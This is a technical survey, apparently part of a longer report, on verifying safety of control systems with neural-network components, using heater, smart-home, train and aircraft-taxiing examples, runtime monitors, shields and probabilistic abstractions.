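Let U be the set of actions that the controller can send to the plant. Suppose the learned part is so flexible that, for any sequence of actions from U, some θ produces it. Then

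Runs(plant with π, θ free) = Runs(plant with u := *)

The two sides have the same runs, because u := * allows any action in U and, for each run on the right, some θ produces its actions. A requirement therefore holds for every θ exactly when it holds for every controller with the same inputs and outputs, including one that chooses actions at random. Since θ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, a proof can use only the behaviour of the plant and any guards between it and the controller.

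Real controllers are less flexible than this. θ stays fixed during a run, and a controller without memory must repeat its action whenever the same state and setting recur, so it can't produce every sequence of actions. This restriction makes no difference to the most common kind of requirement, that the loop never enters an unsafe state. If a run ends in an unsafe state, removing every detour that returns to an already visited state leaves a shorter run that ends in the same unsafe state. The shorter run never requires two different actions in the same state, so a controller without memory can follow it. A ReLU network with enough units can match any finite list of states and actions, so some choice of weights produces this run.

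The network's lack of memory helps prove other requirements. For example, any network without memory satisfies "The controller never gives two different answers to the same request in the same state and setting", whatever its weights. The proof uses the network's design but nothing learned in training.

Some useful requirements hold for every controller. Suppose a heater can deliver at most 2 kilowatts, and a room loses 0.1 kilowatts for each degree it is warmer than the air outside. At 20 degrees above the outside temperature, the room loses heat as fast as the heater can supply it. If the outside temperature never exceeds 10 °C and the room starts below 30 °C, the room will never exceed 30 °C, whatever the controller does.

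In *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, Hellwig (2025) deliberately models the controller as a free choice. At fixed intervals, the model executes u := * and then tests a guard E(x, u), which specifies the actions allowed in each state. The proof shows that any allowed action taken in a set of states S keeps the system safe until the next decision, and that the system is then still in S. According to the 2026 paper of the same name, an optimisation routine can freely choose among the allowed actions at run time. A learned controller could do the same, and the proof would still hold however much the controller was retrained.

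### Two requirements that depend on what was learned

The heater controller from the previous section, with its second weight unknown, is

u = ReLU(x + c) − w·ReLU(x − c)

where x and c lie between 0 and 1 and the requirement is u ≥ 0. If x ≤ c, the second term is zero and u = x + c, so the requirement holds for every w. If x > c, then u = x + c − w(x − c), which is at least zero exactly when

w ≤ (x + c)/(x − c)

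The right-hand side is smallest when c = 0, where it equals 1. The requirement therefore holds for all rooms and settings exactly when w ≤ 1. A verifier that leaves w free will report a violation, such as a power of −2 at w = 3, x = 1 and c = 0, even though the trained network with w = 1 is safe.

Narrowing the range of settings makes more weights acceptable. If residents can't set c below 0.1, the smallest value of the right-hand side is 1.1/0.9, and any w up to about 1.22 is safe. That would include the retrained network with w = 1.1, which failed when c could be 0.

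Similarly, suppose that in a fire a smart home scores evacuating as a learned utility w minus a penalty of 1, scores staying as 0, and chooses the action with the higher score. It is guaranteed to evacuate exactly when w > 1, since at w = 1 the two actions tie and it may stay. If w is left free, the verifier might return the counterexample w = 0.5, which doesn't apply to a house whose training produced w = 50.

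Dennis and colleagues wrote a fire context that lowers this threshold. Leaving the house normally carries a small penalty, but the fire context sets that penalty to 0, so any positive w is enough. The proof would still fail for an unconstrained w, because w could be zero or negative.

In both examples the threshold is more useful than the verdict, as θ > 10 was for the toy house.

### Finding where the learned part matters

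Most systems are too complicated to yield a threshold like this. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017) suggests another way to learn from a failed proof. It searches for violations in systems that contain a learned classifier, using an emergency braking system as its example. It analyses an optimistic version of the system, in which the classifier is always right, and a pessimistic version, which assumes the worst about it. Where the optimistic version fails, better training can't help, and where the pessimistic version succeeds, the classifier can't cause a violation. The classifier's behaviour matters only in the remaining situations.

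The train discussed earlier can be in any of the three kinds of situation. Several kilometres before its stopping point, no choice of acceleration over the next few seconds can cause an overrun. If the remaining distance is less than the braking distance, no controller can prevent an overrun. Between these two cases, the outcome depends on the controller's decision, so testing or further analysis should concentrate there.

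What a developer can prove about those situations depends on what is known about the learned part:

| What is known | What follows | Confidence | Does it depend on which settings the testers sampled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Requirements that hold for every controller | Certain | No |
| The design, and a range for each weight | Requirements that hold for every weight in the ranges | Certain | No |
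| Recorded behaviour, and a limit on how sharply it can vary | Requirements that also hold between the recorded points | Certain if the limit is correct | No, though sparse data give weaker results |
| A probability distribution over the weights | Bounds on the probability that the weights are safe | As good as the distribution | No |
| Recorded behaviour only | A probability that the next run succeeds | Chosen by the developer | Yes |

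"Certain" here assumes that the model of the plant is correct.

### Limits on outputs and weights

The simplest assumption about the design is a limit on the controller's output. If the heater's designer passes u through one more ReLU, the power is never negative, whatever the value of w. The central argument still applies, but with a smaller set U. A controller can satisfy this limit and still behave badly. With w = 3, x = 1 and c = 0, the heater now delivers no power in the coldest possible room.

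A developer can also commit to keeping every weight within a stated range. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, uses the name WSAFE for the problem of deciding whether the output is acceptable for all weights in the ranges and all permitted inputs. The heater's output is acceptable for every permitted input and every w between 0.8 and 1, so the developer can retrain within that range without a new proof.

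Wurm shows that this is a different kind of problem from verifying a fixed network. With known weights, a verifier multiplies unknown inputs by constants. With unknown weights, it has to multiply unknowns by each other. To show how hard this is, Wurm builds networks that contain no ReLU units and only compute weighted sums. The construction works like this:

1. The input is always 1. A connection with an unknown weight p turns it into p.
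2. A second connection with an unknown weight q turns p into p·q.
3. The specification asks whether certain products can equal 1 while certain values add up to others.

Earlier research showed that solving systems of such equations is as hard as solving any system of polynomial equations over the real numbers. Finding unsafe weights is therefore equally hard, although the same networks are easy to verify when their weights are known. For ReLU networks, WSAFE is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary polynomial condition holds for all real values.

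Smaller tolerances don't remove the difficulty, because the result holds even for ranges that shrink as the network grows. Developers also can't simply add the weights as variables to the encodings that many exact verifiers use, because no compact encoding of that type exists unless the complexity classes NP and ∃ℝ are equal. These are worst-case results, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. Wurm's construction uses some weights in two places, and the difficulty is unknown when each weight appears only once or when only one weight is uncertain.

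Practical tools approximate the effect of unknown parameters. *ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) represents the possible error in each weight by a symbol, much as a zonotope represents an uncertain input. If the input is fixed and only one layer's weights vary, that layer's output is linear in the symbols and can be described exactly. If a second layer's weights vary too, the output includes products of symbols, and the tool has to over-approximate.

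One test of ModelStar used 200 images of handwritten digits and a network whose first layer has 802,816 weights. When every weight in that layer could move by up to 0.03% of the layer's weight range, ModelStar proved that 189 of the images would keep their correct label. An earlier method proved this for 52. On a much larger image classifier, checking a tolerance of 1% in one layer took an average of two hours per image.

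Each of these proofs concerns one fixed image. In a configurable controller, x and c vary as well as the weights, so products of unknowns appear even if only one layer is uncertain. The tolerances are also far smaller than the 10% change that retraining made to the heater's weight. Zubair and colleagues were concerned with hardware faults and deliberate tampering, and such tolerances may be enough for small errors of that kind.

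*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) starts from the requirement instead of a given range. It seeks the largest connected region of weights in which every point satisfies the requirement, so a developer can change the weights freely within it. For the heater, this region is w ≤ 1. Computing the largest region exactly is intractable for real networks, so a practical method must use a smaller one, and retraining may move the weights outside it.

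### Limits on how sharply behaviour can vary

A *Lipschitz bound* L means that when the inputs change by d, the output changes by at most L·d. With this bound, a finite number of tests can support a claim about infinitely many inputs. Suppose a tester tries the trained heater at every combination of x and c in steps of 0.01, which takes 10,201 tests. Any other input differs from a tested one by at most 0.005 in each coordinate. For this heater L = 2 is correct, so the power can be at most 0.01 lower than at the nearest tested point. The tests therefore prove u ≥ −0.01, but they can't prove u ≥ 0 because the heater meets that requirement with no margin. The number of tests also grows exponentially with the number of settings.

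Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Scalable Formal Verification via Autoencoder Latent Space Abstraction*, use a related assumption for the whole closed loop. They treat the loop as an unknown function f that takes each state to the next one, and learn an approximation μ from recorded pairs of states. A basic form of the error bound they rely on, for data without noise, is

|μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ σ(x)·√(B² − d*)

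Here σ(x) measures the uncertainty at x and is small near recorded data, d* comes from the data, and B limits how irregular f can be. The method compresses the state to fewer dimensions, builds a finite over-approximation from the learned model, and applies ordinary model checking to it. One of the test systems had 26 dimensions and a neural-network controller.

The result is certain only if B is large enough. The recorded data can't show that it is, because a function with a sharp spike between two recorded states can fit the data as well as one without it. A learned controller might have such a spike if it behaves quite differently at one unusual setting.

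Reed and colleagues give the example of a robot whose network receives laser measurements and a goal orientation, which is a configured input. Their description of the robot's state includes only the robot's own variables and the measurements. To cover every goal, the developer would have to add the goal to the state and collect data for many goals.

### A probability distribution over the weights

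A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) bounds the probability that weights drawn from this distribution are safe for every input in a given set. The method certifies some ranges of weights as safe and others as unsafe. The probability of the safe ranges is a lower bound, and one minus the probability of the unsafe ranges is an upper bound.

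Suppose the heater's w has a normal distribution with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.05. Certifying the range from 0.8 to 1 as safe gives a lower bound of 95.4% on the probability that the controller is safe. Finding one input on which every weight in a range fails is enough to show that the range is unsafe. The input x = 1, c = 0 does this for the range from 1.01 to 1.1, which gives an upper bound of 98.6%. The true probability is 97.7%.

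These figures depend on the distribution over weights but not on how often residents choose each setting, since a weight counts as safe only if it works for every setting. If the controller draws its weights once, this house has a 97.7% probability of being permanently safe. If it draws new weights at every decision, the probability that ten draws in a row are all safe is about 79%.

### When only the behaviour is visible

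A supplier may sell a controller as a sealed unit, so the developer can run it but not see its weights. The weights are fixed but unknown, and any guarantee applies only to this controller, not to every θ. The simplest approach is to count failures. If 299 independent runs all succeed, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, because a controller with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 299 less than 5% of the time.

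*Conformal prediction* goes further and gives a numerical bound for the next run. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose a score for each run, with higher scores being worse. For the smart home, this could be the number of seconds until everyone is outside.
2. Record the scores of K test runs and sort them from lowest to highest.
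3. Choose an acceptable failure probability δ, and round (K + 1)(1 − δ) up to a whole number p.
4. Take the pth lowest score as the bound C. If p is greater than K, there is no finite bound.

If the next run comes from the same distribution as the tests, its score is then at most C with probability at least 1 − δ. This is because the score is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties), so it falls in the lowest p places with probability p/(K + 1), which is at least 1 − δ. The result holds for any architecture and any weights because the proof uses no property of the network.

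Suppose a developer runs fire drills in 99 homes and chooses δ = 0.05. Then p = 95, and if the 95th fastest evacuation took 80 seconds, the next home will take at most 80 seconds with probability at least 95%. This probability averages over the choice of the 99 test homes as well as the next one. For about one in 40 sets of test homes, the bound would cover fewer than 90% of new homes. Stricter guarantees need more runs, with a minimum of 999 for δ = 0.001 compared with 19 for δ = 0.05.

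Residents choose their own settings, whatever confidence level the developer picks. Suppose these homes have the controller with θ = 5, which gives no evacuation order when the slider is at 5 or above, and 2% of the homes in the tested population have such a setting. The 95% guarantee is correct for that population, but it does not protect those 2%. If a tip then spreads online and residents in another 38% of the homes move their sliders from a low position to 7, at least 40% of the homes will get no evacuation order.

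In general, if the probability of any group of settings changes by at most τ, the guarantee falls from 1 − δ to 1 − δ − τ. Here τ = 0.38, so 95% becomes 57%. But nobody knows τ before deployment, and there is no guarantee against a saboteur who looks for the worst setting.

When there are few settings, the developer can avoid this problem by testing each one separately. With eleven slider positions and 19 runs at each, 209 runs give a 95% guarantee at every position. The guarantee then holds for any mix of positions, as long as the choice of positions doesn't depend on the test results and the homes are otherwise similar. With twenty on/off preferences, the same approach would need about 20 million runs.

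Another option is to learn a model of the sealed unit and verify the model. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) learn probabilistic models from recorded sequences of actions and observations. Their algorithm combines the sequences into a tree, merges points with statistically similar futures, and turns the frequencies into probabilities. They model an agent's environment rather than its controller, but they cite earlier work on *black box checking*, which learns and checks models of unknown deterministic systems.

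A proof about a learned model is only as reliable as the recordings the model was learned from. If a controller ignores every thousandth alarm and no recording contains more than fifty alarms, the model will probably respond to every alarm. As with the controllers that read and write on a grid, testing can rule out such a mismatch only if the controller's number of internal states has a known limit.

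### Programs that no algorithm can verify

Some people conclude from the theory of computation that intelligent agents cannot be verified, and *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) proves a precise version of this claim. No algorithm can determine, for every agent, whether it always meets a given standard. An agent here is a program that chooses each action from the history of its actions and perceptions, and a standard is a set of acceptable histories. The standard must rule something out and must always leave the agent an acceptable next action.

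No algorithm can decide, for every possible controller, whether it is safe. Suppose a smart home's controller runs an unrelated program in the background, one step at a time. While that program is running, the controller orders an evacuation whenever there is a fire. Once the program stops, the controller does nothing about fires. The home is safe exactly when the background program never stops, so an algorithm that could decide whether any given controller is safe would also solve the halting problem.

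Jilk's proof uses Rice's theorem, a general result about properties of what programs compute. It also assumes that at least one program meets the standard, which Jilk doesn't establish for every standard. This gap hardly matters in practice, because a standard that no program could meet would be useless.

The theorem concerns a procedure for all agents, but designers don't have to build arbitrary agents. Jilk accepts that people can still prove things about particular agents, such as one that never acts. He also discusses microprocessor design and verification, an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Chip designers succeed despite the theorem because they can choose circuits they know how to check.

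Jilk replies that chips have stable specifications, whereas developers of general intelligence will keep changing theirs and will need a new proof after every change. He expects this to take especially large amounts of work for systems that learn, because a proof must cover every possible history of inputs. His argument agrees with the results on weight ranges above, but it concerns how much work such proofs take and doesn't show that they are impossible.

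For many learned controllers, an algorithm can in principle give an answer. A ReLU network of fixed size performs a fixed number of operations for each decision, so an exact verifier will eventually finish checking one decision. This is true even when the weights are unknown, because WSAFE is a question about polynomials and a long-known algorithm decides all such questions, though it may take far too long. The problem becomes undecidable again when the controller has unlimited memory, like the controllers with unlimited grids in the previous section, or when it can write and run its own programs.

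Jilk considers an agent that builds its own successor. The standard must then define which programs the agent may install, and no algorithm can sort all programs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A designer could allow only successors that come with a proof of acceptability that a simple program can check. Jilk suggests requiring every successor to keep the same separate component that checks each action, although he notes that it may be undecidable whether a given series of actions installs that component.

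## What must the learned component do for the whole system to be safe?

Few useful properties hold for every θ, so it makes sense to ask instead which outputs of the learned part would keep the system safe. The toy house orders an evacuation exactly when θ > c, so the learned part must supply a weight greater than c whenever the alarm sounds. This requirement doesn't depend on how the learned part arrives at the weight, so it stays the same after retraining.

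### The assume-guarantee rule

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* splits a system into two parts and proves something about each. Let M₁ be the conventional part, meaning the plant and the hand-written rules, and let M₂ be the learned part together with its sensors. The notation ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that any system which contains M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the property P. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* uses the simplest version of the rule:

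If ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ‖ M₂, P⟩

M₁ ‖ M₂ denotes the two parts running together, and "true" is an assumption that excludes nothing. A model checker can check the first premise using only a model of the conventional part. The second premise concerns only the learned part.

Choosing A takes some care. In the toy house, "the weight is above 0" is too loose, because the house may still fail to evacuate. "The weight is above 40" is enough for safety, but it rejects a house with θ = 20, which is safe at every slider position. The *weakest assumption* avoids both problems, because the components that meet it are exactly those that keep the system safe. For every possible component N:

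M₁ ‖ N satisfies P if and only if N satisfies A

The weakest assumption depends on which events it may refer to. If it may include slider events, the weakest assumption is θ > c. Otherwise, it is the stricter θ > 10 from earlier, which rejects a house with θ = 5 even if the residents never move the slider from 1.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

The researchers computed weakest assumptions for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A camera photographs the taxiway, and a 24-layer neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. A conventional controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

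The model divides distances and angles into bands. The coarsest version has three bands for distance (left, centre and right) and three for heading (left, straight and right), so the network has nine possible estimates. "Centre" means within 2.7 metres of the line, and "straight" means within about 11.7 degrees. The aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight.

With perfect estimates, the model checker found no violation. With arbitrary estimates, two wrong ones in a row can take the aircraft off the taxiway. For example, if the network first estimates that the aircraft is on the left, the controller turns right, which puts the aircraft in the right band, pointing right. If the network then estimates "centre, straight", the controller goes straight and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

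### Computing the weakest assumption

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Combine M₁ with an *error automaton*, which enters a special error state as soon as the system violates the property. Hide every event that the assumption may not mention.
2. Propagate errors backwards. If a state can lead to the error state through events that the learned part can't prevent, treat that state as an error too. In the example above, the aircraft is bound to leave the taxiway once the controller has received the second wrong estimate, so the error moves back to that estimate.
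3. Make the result deterministic. The same sequence of visible events may leave the system in any of several states, so put those states into one group. If any state in a group is an error, the whole group counts as one.
4. Complete the result. Send any sequence of events that M₁ never produces to an extra, harmless state, because the assumption has no reason to forbid it.
5. Remove the error state and every transition into it. The sequences that remain make up the assumption.

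This procedure adapts a 2002 algorithm for ordinary software. The main change is in step 2, which treats updates to the aircraft's true position as events that the network can't prevent. The network can influence where the aircraft goes next only through its estimates.

For the coarsest model, M₁ has 99 states and the assumption about estimates has 7. With 101 distance bands, M₁ has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. The computation for that case took 81.5 seconds on a laptop. The assumption grows in proportion to the number of bands, while M₁ grows roughly with the square of that number.

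### Which mistakes are harmless

The controller turns nine possible estimates into only three commands, so many wrong estimates still lead to a safe command. A *local specification* lists the acceptable estimates for a given true position and heading. For example, if the aircraft is 2.7 to 8 metres to the right of the line and points right by about 11.7 to 35 degrees, the network must estimate "right, pointing right", "centre, pointing right" or "right, pointing straight", all of which make the controller turn left. The estimate can be off by one band in distance or heading, but not both.

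The published error transitions for the coarsest model give this pattern:

| True position | Commands that cause a violation | Acceptable estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, pointing straight | None | 9 of 9 |
| Centre, pointing to one side | Turning further to that side | 6 of 9 |
| On one side, pointing straight | Turning towards the nearer edge | 6 of 9 |
| On one side, pointing towards the nearer edge | Going straight or turning further | 3 of 9 |

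A network that meets every local specification also satisfies the assumption. Developers can test these specifications on single labelled images in any order, whereas testing the assumption requires sequences of images. The study's industrial partner was using the local specifications to help write requirements for the network.

### Assumptions without the true position

The local specifications come from an assumption that refers to both true positions and estimates. An aircraft normally can't check this assumption in operation, because it relies on the network when it doesn't know its true position. The researchers therefore computed a second assumption that refers only to estimates. An assumption that can refer to fewer events is at least as strict, and often stricter, because step 3 groups more states together.

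In this model, leaving out the true position loses little information. The aircraft starts from a known position, and each command moves it in exactly one way, so the sequence of estimates determines where it is. The seven states of the estimates-only assumption correspond to the seven safe positions that the aircraft can reach.

A real aircraft might skid or start off-centre, and the position inferred from its commands would then be wrong. Modelling this uncertainty makes the assumption stricter. If the aircraft might be either in the left band pointing left or in the right band pointing right, no estimate is safe in both cases, because the first requires a right turn and the second a left turn. The assumption is then empty, so no network can guarantee safety through its estimates alone.

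### Why the assumption becomes a monitor

Completing the proof requires showing that the camera and network always satisfy the assumption. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, explains why this is usually intractable. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ possible values, and nobody has a formal definition of which ones show a lane marking. Treating the camera and network as a single component removes the need for that definition, because the correct output is then the vehicle's true position. But proving that the output is close enough to that position would still require a model of the weather, the light and everything else that affects the image.

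The researchers instead use the estimates-only assumption as a runtime monitor, which aborts the run when an estimate violates it. Using the probabilistic model checker PRISM, they confirm that the monitored model never exceeds either safety limit. This holds however bad the network is, though a worse network triggers more aborts. The model ends at an abort, so a separate argument has to show that the aircraft can stop safely.

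The researchers measured the network's error rates on 11,108 images to find out how often the monitor would abort. The probability of an abort tends to 1 as the run gets longer, but more slowly for a more accurate network. This is expected if each estimate has an independent chance of being wrong. From any position, there is some chance that the next few steps will contain a combination of errors that triggers an abort, and over a long run such a combination will almost certainly occur.

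According to the published rates, when the aircraft points straight, about 30% of the network's estimates have it pointing left. In the coarsest model, these rates imply an abort after about 15 steps on average.

In this model, every abort prevents a real violation. The assumption is the weakest one that keeps the system safe, and the monitor can infer the aircraft's exact position, so it rejects an estimate only when the resulting command would break a limit. Without the monitor, the aircraft would break a limit after the same 15 steps. Reducing aborts therefore requires a better network or a controller that tolerates more errors.

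### Measuring how often a network complies

Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, had already developed a related method for continuous estimates. They replace the camera and network with an *approximate abstraction*, which gives a set of permitted estimates for each true position. For a car that follows a lane, they construct it as follows:

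1. Divide the car's possible positions and headings into cells.
2. In each cell, fit a linear formula that predicts the network's typical estimate from the true values. This captures any consistent bias, such as a tendency to place the car too far left.
3. Find the closest estimate to the predicted one that could make the controller violate a chosen invariant.
4. Permit every estimate within a slightly smaller distance.

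A program verifier checked that code implementing the controller and the car's motion keeps the car safe if every estimate falls in its permitted set. These sets are easier to read than a network, but they are usually stricter than the weakest assumption that guarantees safety, because each has to be a circle (or its higher-dimensional equivalent) around the predicted estimate.

The method doesn't prove that the real network stays within the sets. Hsieh and colleagues instead measured how often it did so on simulated images. With their finest grid, over 90% of the network's estimates were in the permitted set in several cells, but in other cells hardly any were. The worst cells included those where the car was nearly centred and pointing straight ahead. The invariant required the car's tracking error never to increase, and when that error is already close to zero, almost any wrong estimate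 increases it. Hsieh and colleagues consider this less of a problem because the car is where it should be, but the proof still doesn't cover the real network in those cells.

A score of 90% also doesn't mean a 90% probability of safety, because the test images covered each cell uniformly, whereas a real car spends much more time in some positions than others. The score depends on the test conditions too, and rose when the tests included only two-lane roads.

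### From error rates to accident rates

If a network can't always satisfy an assumption, a developer may instead want to know how likely an accident is. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculate this for the taxiing system in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. They replace the camera and network with a *probabilistic abstraction*, a table that gives the probability of each estimate for each true position. The probabilities come from the same 11,108 images. For example, the aircraft pointed straight in 7,035 of them, and the network got the heading right in 4,748 of those, so the table gives a probability of 67.5%.

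The size of the table depends on the number of possible estimates, not the size of the network, so the analysis is fast. For one of the models, PRISM took under a tenth of a second to calculate the probability of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps.

The method's results are not certain, and they depend on how well the images represent real operation. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent samples from a distribution that never changes. They also calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images, but could do so only for runs of up to four steps within a two-hour limit. Those intervals don't account for errors that never occurred in the data. None of the 629 images from the far right of the taxiway led the network to place the aircraft on the left, but the true rate of that error could still be as high as about 0.5%, at 95% confidence.

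Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard, which uses patterns in the network's internal values to detect images the network is likely to misjudge. About 82% of images passed, and the network's accuracy for heading was 76% on those, compared with 70% overall. When an image fails, the system takes another, and aborts after a set number of failures in a row. The guard lowered the calculated probability of an accident, and aborts were rare. In the model, however, each new image passes or fails independently of the last, whereas two images of the same dark taxiway taken a moment apart are likely to fail together.

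### When the light changes

The assumption of a fixed distribution turned out to matter a great deal. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the taxiing images into bright and dark ones. The network's accuracy for heading was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones. They then built a separate probabilistic abstraction for each and calculated the probability of straying too far from the centre line during two periods of 20 steps:

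| First period | Second period | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | All images pooled | 30.7% |

These figures assume at least a 90% chance that the aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight. The pooled figure is about ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for a dark one. An airport that used it might ban safe daytime operation or permit dangerous operation at night.

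Watson and colleagues also give a rule for conditions that change in an unknown order. Suppose there is a condition φ on the probabilities of the possible starting positions such that, whenever φ holds at the start of a period, two things are true whatever the light:

- The probability of an error during the period is at most ε.
- If there is no error, φ holds again at the end.

Then over k periods, in any order, the probability of an error is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

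The order of the periods is therefore unconstrained, like a configured input in the earlier proofs, but the network's errors still have probabilities. The bound weakens over time, reaching 63% after 100 periods when ε = 1%.

The same approach can handle settings that somebody else chooses, such as the layout of a track. In a second case study, a simulated race car drives on a track made of straight segments, left turns and right turns. Starting from a good position, the car had a worst-case error probability of 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns, so a designer could approve it for clockwise tracks only. As with lighting, the analysis covers only the listed segment types, and each type needs its own data.

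Developers may also want to know whether an existing analysis still applies in a new environment. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) replaces each error rate with a confidence interval, then calculates the lowest probability of safety that any rates within those intervals would give. For a new environment, the method uses additional data to estimate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. The result is a nested guarantee, such as "with 90% confidence, at least 95% of runs are safe".

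This confidence is hard to summarise in one number because Peper and colleagues calculate it separately for each small range of true positions. They recommend reporting the median, because a range with little new data can have a very low value even if nothing has changed. But the median could stay high if the network became unreliable only near the edge of a taxiway, where mistakes matter most. Their theorem about new environments uses a more conservative measure, and they give the lowest value as an example. Even the lowest value can overstate the confidence that all the error rates lie within their intervals at once. If each of 100 error rates has an independent 99% chance of lying within its interval, the chance that they all do is about 37%.

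## Can checking each action at run time make any learned controller safe?

Checking each action at run time can make any learned controller satisfy safety properties, under certain conditions. A *control envelope* is the set of actions proved safe in each state. A *shield* is a run-time component that replaces any action outside the envelope with a safe one. Safety then depends on whether the plant model is right, whether the sensors are accurate, and how people change the settings, rather than on the controller's learned weights.

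### The train in differential dynamic logic

The train discussed earlier must not pass a stopping point e. Feng and colleagues state this in *differential dynamic logic*, a logic for proving properties of hybrid programs:

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

The star means "repeat any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula therefore states that if Init is true at the start, Safe is true however long the train runs. The four parts are:

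- Init: A, B and T are positive, and x + v²/(2B) ≤ e.
- Ctrl: either brake at rate B or, if x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e, accelerate at rate A.
- Plant: the train moves for at most T seconds with the chosen acceleration, and never backwards.
- Safe: x ≤ e.

The test in Ctrl adds the distance the train would cover while accelerating for T seconds to the distance it would then need to stop. Suppose v = 20 metres per second, A = 1, B = 2 and T = 1. The train covers 20.5 metres while accelerating and reaches 21 metres per second, from which it needs 110.25 metres to stop. Accelerating is therefore safe only with at least 130.75 metres left. If only 130 metres are left, the shield makes the train brake. One second later it is travelling at 18 metres per second with 111 metres left. Accelerating safely from that speed takes 108.75 metres, so the learned controller can choose again.

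The proof uses the earlier invariant, x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, as its *loop invariant*, which every control cycle must preserve. With acceleration a, x + v²/(2B) changes at the rate v(1 + a/B), which is zero under full braking. When the train accelerates, this quantity grows throughout the cycle, and after T seconds it equals the left-hand side of the test. If the test succeeds, the invariant therefore holds throughout the cycle, even if the cycle lasts less than T seconds.

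θ appears nowhere in this argument, because the model leaves the choice between braking and accelerating open. As in Hellwig's model, the developer can retrain the controller without touching the proof.

The tool ModelPlex turns such a proof into a program that checks actions. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain it with a toy car whose controller sets the velocity directly and must keep the position p positive. The program compares the values before and after each decision, and accepts a new velocity v⁺ if p + Tv⁺ > 0, the recorded position is unchanged and the clock has restarted. This check is simple arithmetic, so it takes little time.

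The shield also needs a fallback action for when it rejects the controller's choice. The developer must prove that the shield permits at least one action whenever the invariant holds. For the train, that action is full braking.

### When someone moves the stopping point

This proof assumes that e stays constant. Suppose the train, travelling at 20 metres per second, needs 100 metres to stop, and the scheduler moves e to 90 metres ahead. Even under full braking, the train passes e at about 6.3 metres per second and stops 10 metres beyond it. The shield raises no alarm, because Ctrl allows braking in every state and the shield doesn't check the invariant, which the change broke.

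The proof shows what test to add. Its argument about a single cycle works for whatever value of e is in force during that cycle. A new value n is therefore acceptable if the invariant holds for n at the moment of the change:

x + v²/(2B) ≤ n

This is an *admission test* for the setting. The modeller can put it at the start of each cycle:

n := * ; ((?(x + v²/(2B) ≤ n) ; e := n) ∪ skip)

The scheduler may request any n. The controller either adopts it after a successful test or keeps the old e (∪ means "or", and skip does nothing). The invariant holds in both cases, so the proof now covers every sequence of requests, including requests chosen to cause an accident.

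The controller must hold each request until its next decision and test it then, because a request that is safe when it arrives may be unsafe by the time the controller can act on it. Suppose a request for a stopping point 110 metres ahead arrives just as the train begins one second of acceleration. The train could stop within 100 metres at that moment, so the request would pass if tested immediately. A second later, the train has 89.5 metres left but needs 110.25 metres to stop.

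A requested stopping point that is refused once will fail the test for the rest of the journey. The earliest point at which the train can stop is x + v²/(2B), which never decreases because the train can't brake harder than B. The controller could offer the earliest point it can still accept, which is 100 metres ahead in this example.

The train can still crash after refusing a setting, however. If the scheduler moved e because a tree had fallen 90 metres ahead, the train will hit the tree whatever its software does. The proof guarantees only that the train respects the last stopping point it accepted, so the scheduler needs a rule of its own, such as keeping the track clear up to the old e until the train accepts a new one.

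Other settings can be checked the same way, by putting the new value into the invariant and testing whether the current state satisfies it. In the toy house with θ = 5, the result is c < 5, which doesn't depend on the state. For the train, whether a setting is safe can change from one moment to the next. The invariant also shows which changes need no test. Moving e further away always preserves it. Changing A for passenger comfort is also harmless as long as the shield uses the new value in its own test, because A doesn't appear in x + v²/(2B) ≤ e. A gentle-braking mode that lowers B from 2 to 1 needs a test because it doubles the stopping distance to 200 metres.

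Sometimes the new setting is a different safety requirement. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, shield a neural network that balances a pendulum. They search for a simple program that imitates the network and an invariant that proves the program safe. One such program sets the control action to −12.05η − 5.87ω, where η is the pendulum's angle and ω its angular velocity. If the network's next action would take the pendulum outside the invariant, the program acts instead.

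If an operator tightens the limit on the pendulum's angle from 90 degrees to 30, Zhu's team keep the old network and construct a new program and invariant, which they found much easier than retraining. Switching to the new shield while the pendulum is moving would still require checking that its current state lies inside the new invariant.

### Learning about the plant while it runs

Wet rails or worn brakes can also double a train's stopping distance, and no test can reject these conditions. A fixed shield has to assume the worst brakes the train might have. Feng and colleagues' shield instead starts with cautious bounds and tightens them using measurements.

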